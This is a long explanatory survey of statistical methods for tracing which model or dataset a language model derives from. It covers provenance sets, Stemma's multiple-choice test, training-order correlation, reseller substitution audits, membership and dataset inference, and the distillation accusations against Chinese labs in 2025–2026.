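A test that picks one winner can't report both parents of a merged model, or a parent and a grandparent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore return a set of likely ancestors. They measure each candidate's distance from the suspect, for example as the share of prompts on which the next tokens differ, and then proceed as follows:

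1. Find the candidate whose distance is furthest below the average for all candidates, relative to its variability.
2. For each prompt, shuffle the distances among the candidates, and see how far below average the closest one then falls. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a result as extreme as the real one, move the closest candidate into the set and start again with those that remain.
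4. Otherwise, stop.

Qiu and colleagues tested this method on 455 models with up to about 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set it selected contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The test cases came from chains of fine-tuning, so the two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method handles merges.

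The method has a mathematical guarantee that, in the limit of very many prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate, here 5%. This limits missed links but not false ones, since a procedure that always returned all 50 candidates would also satisfy the guarantee.

The shuffling in step 2 assumes that, once the ancestors are removed, the remaining candidates are all equally far from the suspect. Kuditipudi and colleagues' ten controls don't fit this assumption, because their agreement with Pythia-1.4B ranged from 49% to 65%. With 100,000 prompts, two equally close models would rarely differ by more than half a percentage point. The procedure will therefore probably treat the closest unrelated model as significantly close and add it to the set.

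The sets still stayed small in the experiments, but the reported p-values don't fit the assumption either. If unrelated candidates were equally distant, the p-values for groups without an ancestor would average about 0.5, whereas Qiu and colleagues report averages above 0.85. In practice, the procedure seems more conservative than its theory predicts. Its low number of false links is an experimental result and may not hold for other candidates.

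The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates tied for closest to the suspect. But in Qiu and colleagues' measurements, similarity to the suspect fell with each generation, so parents and grandparents were not tied. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case behind the 96% figure. The experiments also didn't include siblings, since every candidate was either an ancestor or unrelated. An investigator should expect some siblings among the candidates, and a sibling might be as close to the suspect as their common parent is.

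### Comparing wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Free text is hard to compare because two models can express the same choice in different words. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) avoid this problem in *Stemma* by using multiple-choice questions. They look for questions to which the candidate parent consistently gives the same wrong answer, because many unrelated models will answer correctly but few will share a particular mistake.

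Their program starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. It asks the candidate each question four times, moving the options so that each one appears once under every letter. It keeps a question only if:

- the candidate picks the same wrong option in more than half of the four versions
- that option is on average at least as probable as its strongest rival
- an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, picks that option less than half the time.

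The program then selects the 40 questions on which the candidate's preference is strongest and Phi agrees with it least. The investigator asks the suspect all four versions of each question. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the candidate's usual choice, and unreadable answers count as mismatches.

In one example, the candidate was the base model Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its chat version chose the same answer as the base model on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the chat version matched the base model on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 10, which is what random guessing among four options would give.

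The main test used 56 models in seven families and compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). One per cent of the unrelated pairs is only about seven, and the researchers set the threshold using these same pairs. The true false positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be nearly 2% even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because they all come from the same seven families.

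In this test, "related" means in the same family. Each family's chat model served as a candidate parent for its own base model and for its siblings, so a high score doesn't identify the parent. The families also included distilled models, but the program had to link these to the model whose weights they started from, not to their teacher. The test therefore doesn't show whether Stemma can detect distillation.

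An investigator needs the candidate's probabilities for the answer letters to build the questions, but needs only written answers from the suspect. A company that suspects someone of using its model can get these probabilities, as can anyone investigating a candidate with public weights. A regulator can't test a closed candidate without its developer's help, unless the API returns the necessary probabilities.

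Zhang and colleagues assume the provider may know how Stemma works but doesn't know which questions the investigator will ask and doesn't try to interfere. A provider that deliberately adapts its service could defeat tests of this kind, and the measured error rates don't apply to such a provider.

### System prompts and chat templates

A chat service usually puts the user's text into a template that marks it as a message and may add standing instructions, called a system prompt. The default template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models includes a statement that the model is Qwen. A service's answer to "Which model are you?" may therefore come from the system prompt rather than the model's weights.

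Chat templates made the older tests much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues ran several of these tests on Stemma's benchmark, using plain text for base models and the usual template for chat models. They measured AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. Model Provenance Testing scored 0.556, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, Model Provenance Testing and ZeroPrint each found 19% of related pairs.

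When the researchers gave every model plain text, Model Provenance Testing's AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Model Provenance Testing therefore works well only when both models receive text in the same form, and users of a commercial chat service generally can't turn off its template. Stemma still did better at a 1% false positive rate, finding 90% of related pairs compared with 82% for the best other method.

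The researchers also tried 11 other configurations of each family's chat model, including role-play instructions, requests to reason step by step, retrieved documents and different randomness settings. Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. The new configurations all used the unaltered weights of a chat model, while many suspects in the main test had been fine-tuned further, merged or compressed, so this result doesn't mean that system prompts make detection easier.

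### Searching many candidates

Stemma's error rates look good for testing one suspected parent but are much less impressive in a search. Suppose that an investigator compares a deployed model with 1,000 candidates, exactly one of which is its parent, and that the other 999 are unrelated to it. The expected results are

true flags: 1 × 0.878 = 0.878
false flags: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99
precision: 0.878 / (0.878 + 9.99) ≈ 8%.

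The investigator would have about ten false flags and, most of the time, one true one. Reducing the number of candidates changes the base rate, and with it the precision, as in record linkage:

| Candidates | Expected true flags | Expected false flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 9.99 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 82% |

If the real false positive rate were 2%, the search of 1,000 candidates would produce 20 false flags and a precision of 4%.

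The 82% precision holds only if the parent is always on the shortlist. If the investigator's shortlists include it only 90% of the time, the search finds the parent in 79% of cases instead of 88%, and precision falls to about 81%. When the parent is missing, every flag is false. Siblings on the shortlist would lower precision further, since Stemma should flag most of them too.

A shortlist also saves work, because every candidate needs its own 40 questions. Building them took about four and a half minutes per candidate on the researchers' equipment, and testing a suspect took 38 seconds. Checking 1,000 candidates would take about 75 hours of preparation and 160,000 queries to the suspect. Checking 20 would take an hour and a half and 3,200 queries.

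Configuration files and tokenizers aren't available for most closed services, so the shortlist has to come from other evidence. A leaked identifier like the one in Cursor's traffic can narrow the shortlist to one model. Release dates can rule out models that came out too late.

### Testing against the order of the training data

Every test so far compares how two models behave, so a shared dataset can always make the result misleading. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead look for a trace of one training run. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. A derived model inherits this pattern. If the suspect predicts a base model's later training examples better than its earlier ones, the suspect probably derives from that model.

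The test requires the base model's training examples and their positions in the training order. The investigator takes a random sample of these examples, obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, r, between the probabilities and the positions.

The p-value is valid for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' permutation test, with the order of the training examples in place of the order of the hidden units. If the suspect has no connection with that training run, its probabilities would have been the same however the developer had shuffled the examples. This holds even if the suspect was trained on the same examples, because a separate training run would have its own shuffle.

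The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. For n examples, the test statistic is

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²)).

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give t = 1, which is no evidence of a link. A million examples give t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, which adds noise. Subtracting an independent model's log probabilities removes much of this noise, which reduced the amount of text needed about tenfold.

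Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, another family of research models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. The three clearest failures among the Pythia models were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting text in general.

The test also distinguished the two versions of Pythia-1.4B that had looked like parent and child. The version trained on the full Pile had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ when tested against its own training order and 0.15 when tested against the other version's.

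The method also revealed an apparent mistake in a developer's own records. According to its documentation, EleutherAI trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on the Pile with duplicates removed. The p-value was 0.91 when tested against that training order, but about 10⁻⁶⁰ against the order for the full Pile. The published weights almost certainly come from a different dataset than their name indicates. Researchers commonly use this model to study how training works.

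Unlike a similarity score, this test gives some information about which model derives from the other. The suspect can reflect the order of the data in a training run only if that run influenced it, directly or through another model. That influence need not involve inherited weights, because a student trained on the base model's answers also depends on the run. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't measure whether such distillation would leave a detectable trace.

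The proof also requires that nobody chose the order of the examples after seeing the suspect model's outputs. A dishonest accuser could sort the examples by the probabilities the model assigns them and present the result as a training log. An investigator should ask for evidence that the order is older than the dispute, such as a dated hash of the log.

Few developers publish their training data, let alone its order, so for now the test is mainly useful to developers who suspect that someone has used their model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could let outsiders check the result by disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

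If an API returns no probabilities, the investigator can estimate them by asking for the next token and recording whether it matches the training text. This method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model with seven billion weights, using 3 million examples and one query for each. The researchers estimated that testing a cheap commercial model would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices if the API returned the probabilities.

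Sometimes an investigator can't query the suspect model and has only text that it may have written, such as social media posts. One version of the test repeats the last part of the base model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. The results were erratic because there were only two retrained copies for comparison. Another version works without retraining, by counting short phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens of text.

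| Method | Needed from the candidate parent | Needed from the suspect | Amount of querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | Next tokens | Next tokens | 500–3,000 prompts |
| Model Provenance Set | Next tokens | Next tokens | 15,000–100,000 prompts |
| Stemma | Probabilities of answer letters | Written answers | 160 questions per candidate |
| Training-order test | Training examples in order | Probabilities, or many next tokens | 100,000 to several million examples |

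The 500-prompt figure for Model Provenance Testing depends on choosing prompts that the candidate and control models answer differently. Nikolić and colleagues found that 500 such prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

### Routing and silent model changes

These tests assume that one model gives all the answers. If a service sends half its requests to a model derived from the candidate and half to an unrelated one, its score will fall between the scores those models would get separately. With the scores from the Qwen example, the service would match on about 24 or 25 of the 40 questions, and an investigator might mistake it for a single, heavily altered derivative. Stemma's tests didn't include such mixtures.

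Researchers who study resellers have worked on the related question of whether a service runs the model it advertises. An early method, model equality testing (2024), collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the method accurate but criticises the cost of repeated sampling and the method's sensitivity to harmless differences, such as a reseller's own system prompt.

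KBF uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of the advertised model's knowledge. The auditor keeps questions to which the official service repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong, and measures how often those answers later change. The auditor then puts the questions to the reseller and tests whether the reseller's answers differ from the original ones more often than the official service's later answers did. On four models, the official services repeated their earlier answers 84–93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time.

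Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 commercial models and detected all 155 substitutions that could benefit a dishonest reseller. None of the 16 honest comparisons failed, but with so few comparisons, the false alarm rate could be as high as 17%. In a field study of 28 endpoints on six platforms, seven endpoints failed. If all 28 were honest, only one or two failures would be expected by chance at the 5% threshold. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

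Partial routing is harder to detect because most answers are genuine. Suppose that the official model contradicts its recorded answers 10% of the time and a substitute does so 40% of the time. If a reseller sends 15% of requests to the substitute, the expected rate is

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 40% = 14.5%.

An auditor who knows the substitute can calculate the share of requests sent to it: (14.5 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 15%. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected 95% of cases with substitution rates as low as 15%. The estimated share applies only to the auditor's own requests, because a service might route by subject, sending questions about obscure facts to one model and programming tasks to another.

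Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. If an auditor recorded the official answers in March and tested a reseller in June, an update in between could make an honest reseller look dishonest. To test for partial routing, Fang and colleagues compare each batch of answers with a recent check of the official service, and they recommend new questions for each version of the model. An investigator testing for derivation should complete the queries within a short period, record the date and settings of each, and repeat some of the first questions at the end. If those answers have changed by more than the service's usual variation, the results may come from two different models.

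## Testing which data a model was trained on

A model can derive from a dataset as well as from another model. A publisher may suspect that a developer trained a model on its articles, or a clinic may suspect that a chatbot was trained on its patients' questions. Outsiders get only a summary of the training data under disclosure laws, so they often have to look for traces of the data in the model itself.

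### Scoring a text by how well a model predicts it

Membership inference tests whether particular data were in a model's training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on commercial classification services such as Google's and Amazon's. They trained a second model to recognise how a service's predictions on its training records differed from its predictions on other records.

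For a language model, the simplest test measures the loss on a text, which is low if the model predicts the text well:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the training examples. As *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, examples with a low loss are therefore more likely, on average, to have been in the training data. The tester needs gray-box access to get the probabilities.

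To choose a threshold, the tester scores texts that the model can't have seen. If ten of 1,000 unseen articles have a loss below 2.0, a threshold of 2.0 appears to give a false positive rate of 1%.

Some texts, such as standard legal notices, have a low loss in any model. Testers try to correct for this by looking only at the least probable tokens, or by comparing the loss with an independent model's. But for text from pretraining there is very little to detect, because a model sees most of that text about once and the training data often include near-copies of "unseen" texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a study by Duan and colleagues in which these tests did barely better than guessing on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights.

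### The missing comparison group

Other researchers had reported much better results, but many of their tests seem to have detected differences in date or style. They typically used texts from before a model's training cut-off as the seen group and later texts as the unseen group. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), simple classifiers without access to any model separated the two groups better than the published tests did. For example, an article that mentions an event from 2023 can't have been in a dataset collected in 2022, so a classifier can label it as unseen from its text alone.

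*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better test data wouldn't solve the problem. An accuser has to show that the model would probably not have predicted the article so well if the developer had left it out. Measuring how often it would have done so anyway, the false positive rate, would mean retraining the model many times without the article. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know what else was in the training data, and retraining a large model even once costs too much.

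Testing the same model on other articles it wasn't trained on does not measure the false positive rate for the disputed article. Suppose a model trained without the disputed article would still have a 50% chance of predicting it well, depending on chance differences in training, but would never predict the other unseen articles well. Tests on those other articles would then give a false positive rate of zero, when the rate for the disputed article is 50%.

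Some researchers have tried to make the groups more alike by using texts from just before and just after the cut-off. One study compared scientific preprints from the month before OpenLLaMA's cut-off of February 2023 with preprints from the month after. This removes most of the difference in date, but the test gives no evidence about older texts. It may also fail to detect that a model was trained on preprints, because a developer whose latest data are from February may have collected its preprints a year earlier. Stated cut-off dates are also sometimes wrong.

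An author could instead test whether a model predicts a published text better than its unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, which may make it easier to predict. Publication also changes what other people write, and the model may have trained on that writing. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the Harry Potter books would still predict their text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data would have included reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter. For the same reason, ChatGPT's ability to summarise a book doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the book, though some authors have used this ability as evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

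### Testing many documents together

A signal too weak to identify one document may be detectable across thousands. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, works as follows:

1. Collect a suspect set of documents and a comparison set that the model hasn't seen.
2. Calculate several membership scores for every document.
3. On part of both sets, learn which combination of scores separates them best.
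4. On the rest, test whether the suspect documents score significantly higher.

Suppose that training on a document raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single document this is useless, since a seen document would outscore an unseen one only 53% of the time. With n documents in each set, the test statistic is

z = 0.1 × √(n/2),

which is about 2.2 for 1,000 documents (p ≈ 0.01) and 7.1 for 10,000 (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). But if the suspect documents are slightly easier to predict for some other reason, and this also raises their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the p-values will be the same. Adding documents makes a false link look more certain.

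In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran dataset inference and two alternative methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The data included parts of the Pile, fine-tuning datasets for Polish language models, and benchmarks, which are public question sets used to compare models. Developers may train on a benchmark's training questions but are supposed to leave its test questions out of training.

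Dataset inference did well under ideal conditions. On Pythia models and four parts of the Pile, it produced no false positives and missed only the web pages from Common Crawl. It did much worse on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The method flagged all three sets of training questions in all three sizes of the model, so six of its nine positive results were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty or style. The method also failed to detect that seven medical models had trained on a set of medical exam questions.

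*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) replaces the unseen documents in the comparison set with imitations, written by a small language model trained to copy the style of the suspect documents. The method then checks whether adding membership scores makes it easier to tell real text from imitations than using the wording alone. When the small model was trained on 2,000 documents, its imitations were poor and only 12 of 32 results were correct. Training it on nearly the full collections raised that to 23. A newspaper's archive may be large enough for this method, but a typical benchmark is too small.

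The remaining method, CoDeC, puts another example from the same dataset before each document the model is tested on. The added example usually improves predictions for unfamiliar material, so CoDeC counts how often predictions get worse and treats this as a sign of training. In the tests on the Pile, CoDeC flagged every collection, whether or not the model had trained on it. It may show that a model is familiar with a type of material, but it can't show which documents the developer used.

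*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a control that can catch some false links. The auditor repeats the comparison on a "blind" model whose developer used entirely different data. If the comparison also links the blind model to the suspect set, the two sets of documents differ in some way other than whether the model was trained on them. This control would probably have exposed the false links for MMLU and DROP, but it requires a model that certainly wasn't trained on the suspect documents.

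### When the developer rewords the data

A developer who expects an audit can reword the training texts. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe a dispute with three parties. A prosecutor claims that a text was in the training data and can query the model. The accused developer keeps the data secret and may have paraphrased it. A judge, who can't see the data either, has to set a threshold for the membership score. The researchers argue that the score is unreliable evidence if a developer can move it across that threshold by rewording the training text.

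They tested this by fine-tuning a Llama model with three billion weights on texts from five collections, including Wikipedia and PubMed. Other language models had reworded some versions of these texts while keeping their meaning and structure. The researchers then ran eight membership tests using the original wording. The table gives averages over the five collections for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

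| | Original text | Reworded | Reworded, without names, numbers or dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, average of eight tests | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| AUC, best test | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives, average | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives, best test | 17% | 6% | 2% |

The best test compares the model's loss on a text with that of an independent model. A positive result is about 17 times as probable for a text the model was trained on in its original wording as for a text it wasn't trained on. This likelihood ratio falls to about 6 if the training text was reworded. The two groups of texts were fairly matched, because a classifier using only their words could not tell them apart better than chance, but nobody could be sure of that in a real dispute.

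Rewording didn't make the data less useful. Three language models graded the answers, giving average scores of 52.8 to models fine-tuned on reworded text, 49.5 to those fine-tuned on the original and 47.8 to the base model. When the researchers updated all of the weights instead of using adapters, tests could still partly detect the training data after rewording, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a developer with something to hide didn't train on the data, and a positive result needs other support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, not on tests of the model.

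### Marks chosen at random before release

The owner of a text can get a valid error rate by preparing before publication. Zhang and colleagues recommend a ranking test, which needs no assumptions about the rest of the training data. A publisher might carry it out like this:

1. Generate 100 random strings of characters.
2. Choose one at random and hide it in the code of the published web pages.
3. Keep the other 99 secret, and deposit a dated hash of the chosen string so that nobody can swap it later.
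4. When a suspect model appears, measure its loss on all 100 strings and rank them.

If the developer never used the marked pages, the publisher's choice of string could not have affected the model, so the published string is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Ranking first therefore gives p = 0.01, and ranking third gives p = 0.03. In general, a publisher who counts the top k of K strings as a match has a false positive rate of at most k/K. As in Zhu and colleagues' permutation test, random shuffling provides the comparison group that an outsider otherwise lacks.

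A publisher who tests many models needs more held-back strings. With 99 of them, if 50 developers never used the pages, the chance that the published string comes first in at least one of their models is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 9,999, the chance is about 0.5%.

The string has to be meaningless so that nobody discusses or quotes it as they would a character's name. Someone may still copy the whole page, including the string, to another site. A match therefore shows that the marked text reached the model, but not that the developer took it from the publisher.

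*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) made this work for models that return only text. The method marks documents with Unicode characters that are invisible on screen, so the wording doesn't change. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, which alternate through a document. The auditor later sends the model passages that contain the cue and checks whether it produces the reply, then does the same with held-back marks.

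They fine-tuned two models with seven billion weights on collections of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, usually with marks in 40 of them. The test detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%), and no reply from a held-back mark appeared in over 100,000 attempts. They describe this as a false positive rate of 0%, but with 99 held-back marks they can prove only that the rate is at most 1%.

Their estimates of missed links are too optimistic because they assume that each prompt succeeds or fails independently. Under that assumption, the chance of missing a mark in 40 news articles with the Mistral model is about 10⁻²⁵. Yet the one undetected mark, out of only five, occurred in this setting. The failures must be strongly correlated, perhaps because a model occasionally fails to learn a mark at all. A publisher could reduce the risk by using different marks in different parts of its collection.

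The marks survived six standard data-cleaning programs, but a developer who knows about them can delete all invisible characters. Deletion causes missed links rather than false ones, because it doesn't make the published mark outrank the others. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning with adapters and don't claim that the marks would survive pretraining or reinforcement learning.

A mark made by changing a text's words is harder to delete, but authors may object to the changes. *LexiMark* (2025) substitutes words and reports p-values below 0.05, on average, from as few as six records the model was trained on and six it was not. The test compares these two groups, so its p-values are valid only if the groups are otherwise alike. Ranking the mark against others that were held back does not require the groups to be alike.

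An owner who published without marks can try to make the model reproduce the text. If a short prompt produces a long and unusual passage word for word, coincidence is practically impossible. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence and mention 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, as a typical minimum length. Such attempts rarely succeed, though, so a failure is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the text.

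### Auditing fine-tuning data without marks

Fine-tuning datasets are often small and valuable, and developers usually train on them several times, which leaves stronger traces than pretraining does. Two recent methods look for these traces when the data contain no marks and the model returns only text.

CatShift, from *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), requires permission to fine-tune the suspect model. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The auditor trains the model on half of the disputed dataset and compares its answers on the other half before and after this training. The auditor also makes this comparison on data the model certainly hasn't seen. If the answers change by a significantly different amount on the disputed data, the auditor concludes that the model had probably been trained on the dataset before the audit. The comparison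 data must resemble the disputed data, or the difference may have nothing to do with earlier training.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, need only the model's answers and a sample of the owner's data. They start with blank or neutral prompts, since questions taken from the owner's data could lead any model to imitate them. They then alter the model's own answers to create new prompts and collect about 2,000 responses. The similarity between these responses and the owner's data is

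similarity = m / e^(kγ),

where m measures how far the two sets cover the same subjects, γ measures how much their characteristic vocabulary differs, and k sets how heavily that difference counts. The audit reports a match if the score is above 0.5 with 95% confidence.

In one experiment, the owner was an online clinic with a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. The developer paraphrased 7,000 of these and trained on the paraphrases, but claimed to have used conversations written by ChatGPT. Ordinary membership inference identified the wrong dataset. The ChatGPT conversations were easier for the model to predict, even though it wasn't trained on them, because synthetic text is simpler. The new method gave the clinic's data a higher score than the ChatGPT conversations in all three models tested.

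Huang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 95.62% and a false positive rate of 4.38%, averaged over a range of thresholds. They chose the thresholds using the same datasets, so both figures are probably too favourable. They also tested only three datasets that the models had not been trained on: the ChatGPT conversations, a set of medical flashcards, and court opinions from Arizona, which they compared with opinions from Delaware. The words that best distinguished the two states' opinions included "Delaware" and "Arizona", and most disputed datasets contain no equivalent words.

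The audit also gave high scores to parts of the clinic's data that the developer hadn't used. This helps an owner who doesn't know which records someone took, but it means a match identifies a kind of data and not particular records. A developer that had lawfully obtained similar conversations from another clinic might fail the audit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, warn that independently collected but similar data can mislead such methods. None of the three innocent datasets tested that case with real patients.

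The methods differ in the access they require and in how far anyone can trust their error rates:

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What the data owner needs | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Probabilities | Unseen texts that are otherwise alike | Unknown in a real dispute |
| Dataset inference | Probabilities | Over 1,000 suspect documents and as many similar unseen ones | Valid only if the two sets are alike |
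| CatShift | Answers, and permission to fine-tune | The dataset and similar unseen data | Valid only if the two sets are alike |
| Similarity of responses | Answers | A sample of the dataset | About 4%, from three innocent datasets |
| Invisible marks | Answers | A mark inserted before release, with others held back | At most 1% with 99 held-back marks |

Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test belongs with the marks, since its error rate also comes from a random choice made in advance.

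### Signs of distillation

Distillation trains a model on the answers of another model, called the teacher. The teacher's developer usually doesn't know which answers a rival collected, and never sees the rival's training set. Investigators therefore rely on similarities in style, cases where a model names the wrong developer as its own, and records of traffic to the teacher.

A student often picks up its teacher's favourite phrases, way of laying out an answer and some of its mistakes. Huang and colleagues trained students with a teacher that had learned from the clinic's conversations or another owner's data, using different text to transfer the knowledge. The students' responses still scored 0.60 to 0.81 against the owners' data and at most 0.46 against the innocent datasets.

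However, a similar style has several innocent explanations. The Web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and any developer that collects web pages will pick up some of it. Open datasets also include model output. The developer of SmolLM3 used data that Llama had helped to select, but may never have queried Llama. Two developers may also have bought examples from the same supplier. An investigator should compare the suspected model with others released at about the same time, because their developers collected much the same web text. If the suspected model resembles the alleged teacher no more than those other models do, the similarity is not evidence of deliberate distillation.

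Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product. A model that calls itself Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers, but the name may also come from conversations that users posted online or from a reseller's system prompt. Suppose that 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes make this mistake, and so do 20% of other models. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so seeing the mistake raises a 10% probability that the model was distilled from Claude to only 25%. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer can easily remove or replace the teacher's name in the data before training.

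The teacher's provider can also examine its own traffic to see which accounts sent requests, how they paid, and whether thousands of them asked variations of the same question. These records are much harder to explain away than a similar style, but they don't show how the answers were used. A company might query a rival's model to compare it with its own or to help its engineers write software. A lab can also obtain answers without sending any requests itself. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that providers find it hard to stop the purchase of other people's conversations with a model.

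### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. Anthropic published much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

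| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

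To show that a company's released model derives from Claude, Anthropic would need to establish that the accounts querying Claude belonged to the company, that the company trained on Claude's answers, and that this training contributed to the released model. Most of the published evidence concerns the accounts, and even that evidence calls for some caution because the labs allegedly used resellers, which mixed their traffic with that of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

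The content of the requests suggests that the companies wanted training data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria. A developer could use the reasoning as training examples and the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company only testing a competitor's products might also switch that quickly, but it would be unlikely to need 13 million exchanges.

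Anthropic published no tests of the three companies' models, so it is an inference that any released model was trained on the collected answers. The number of exchanges isn't enough to determine how much a model learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be negligible in pretraining, but that is about 20 times as many examples as Huang and colleagues used to fine-tune a model. Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic released counts, descriptions and one approximate prompt, but no logs. Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of the findings. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

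In a June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that Alibaba didn't answer their request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common in the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold back China's development.

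In July, the dispute turned to a particular model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed out the lack of public evidence for US claims that Moonshot had used distillation to build it. Some also drew attention to the model's technical innovations, but a developer can use both new techniques and distillation. The researchers are right about the evidence. Records of what Moonshot's accounts did before February can't show what went into a model released in July.

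On 8 September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. By then or soon after, Anthropic had attributed such campaigns to seven labs in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that these disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Common use may bear on whether distillation is wrong, but not on whether a particular company did it. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

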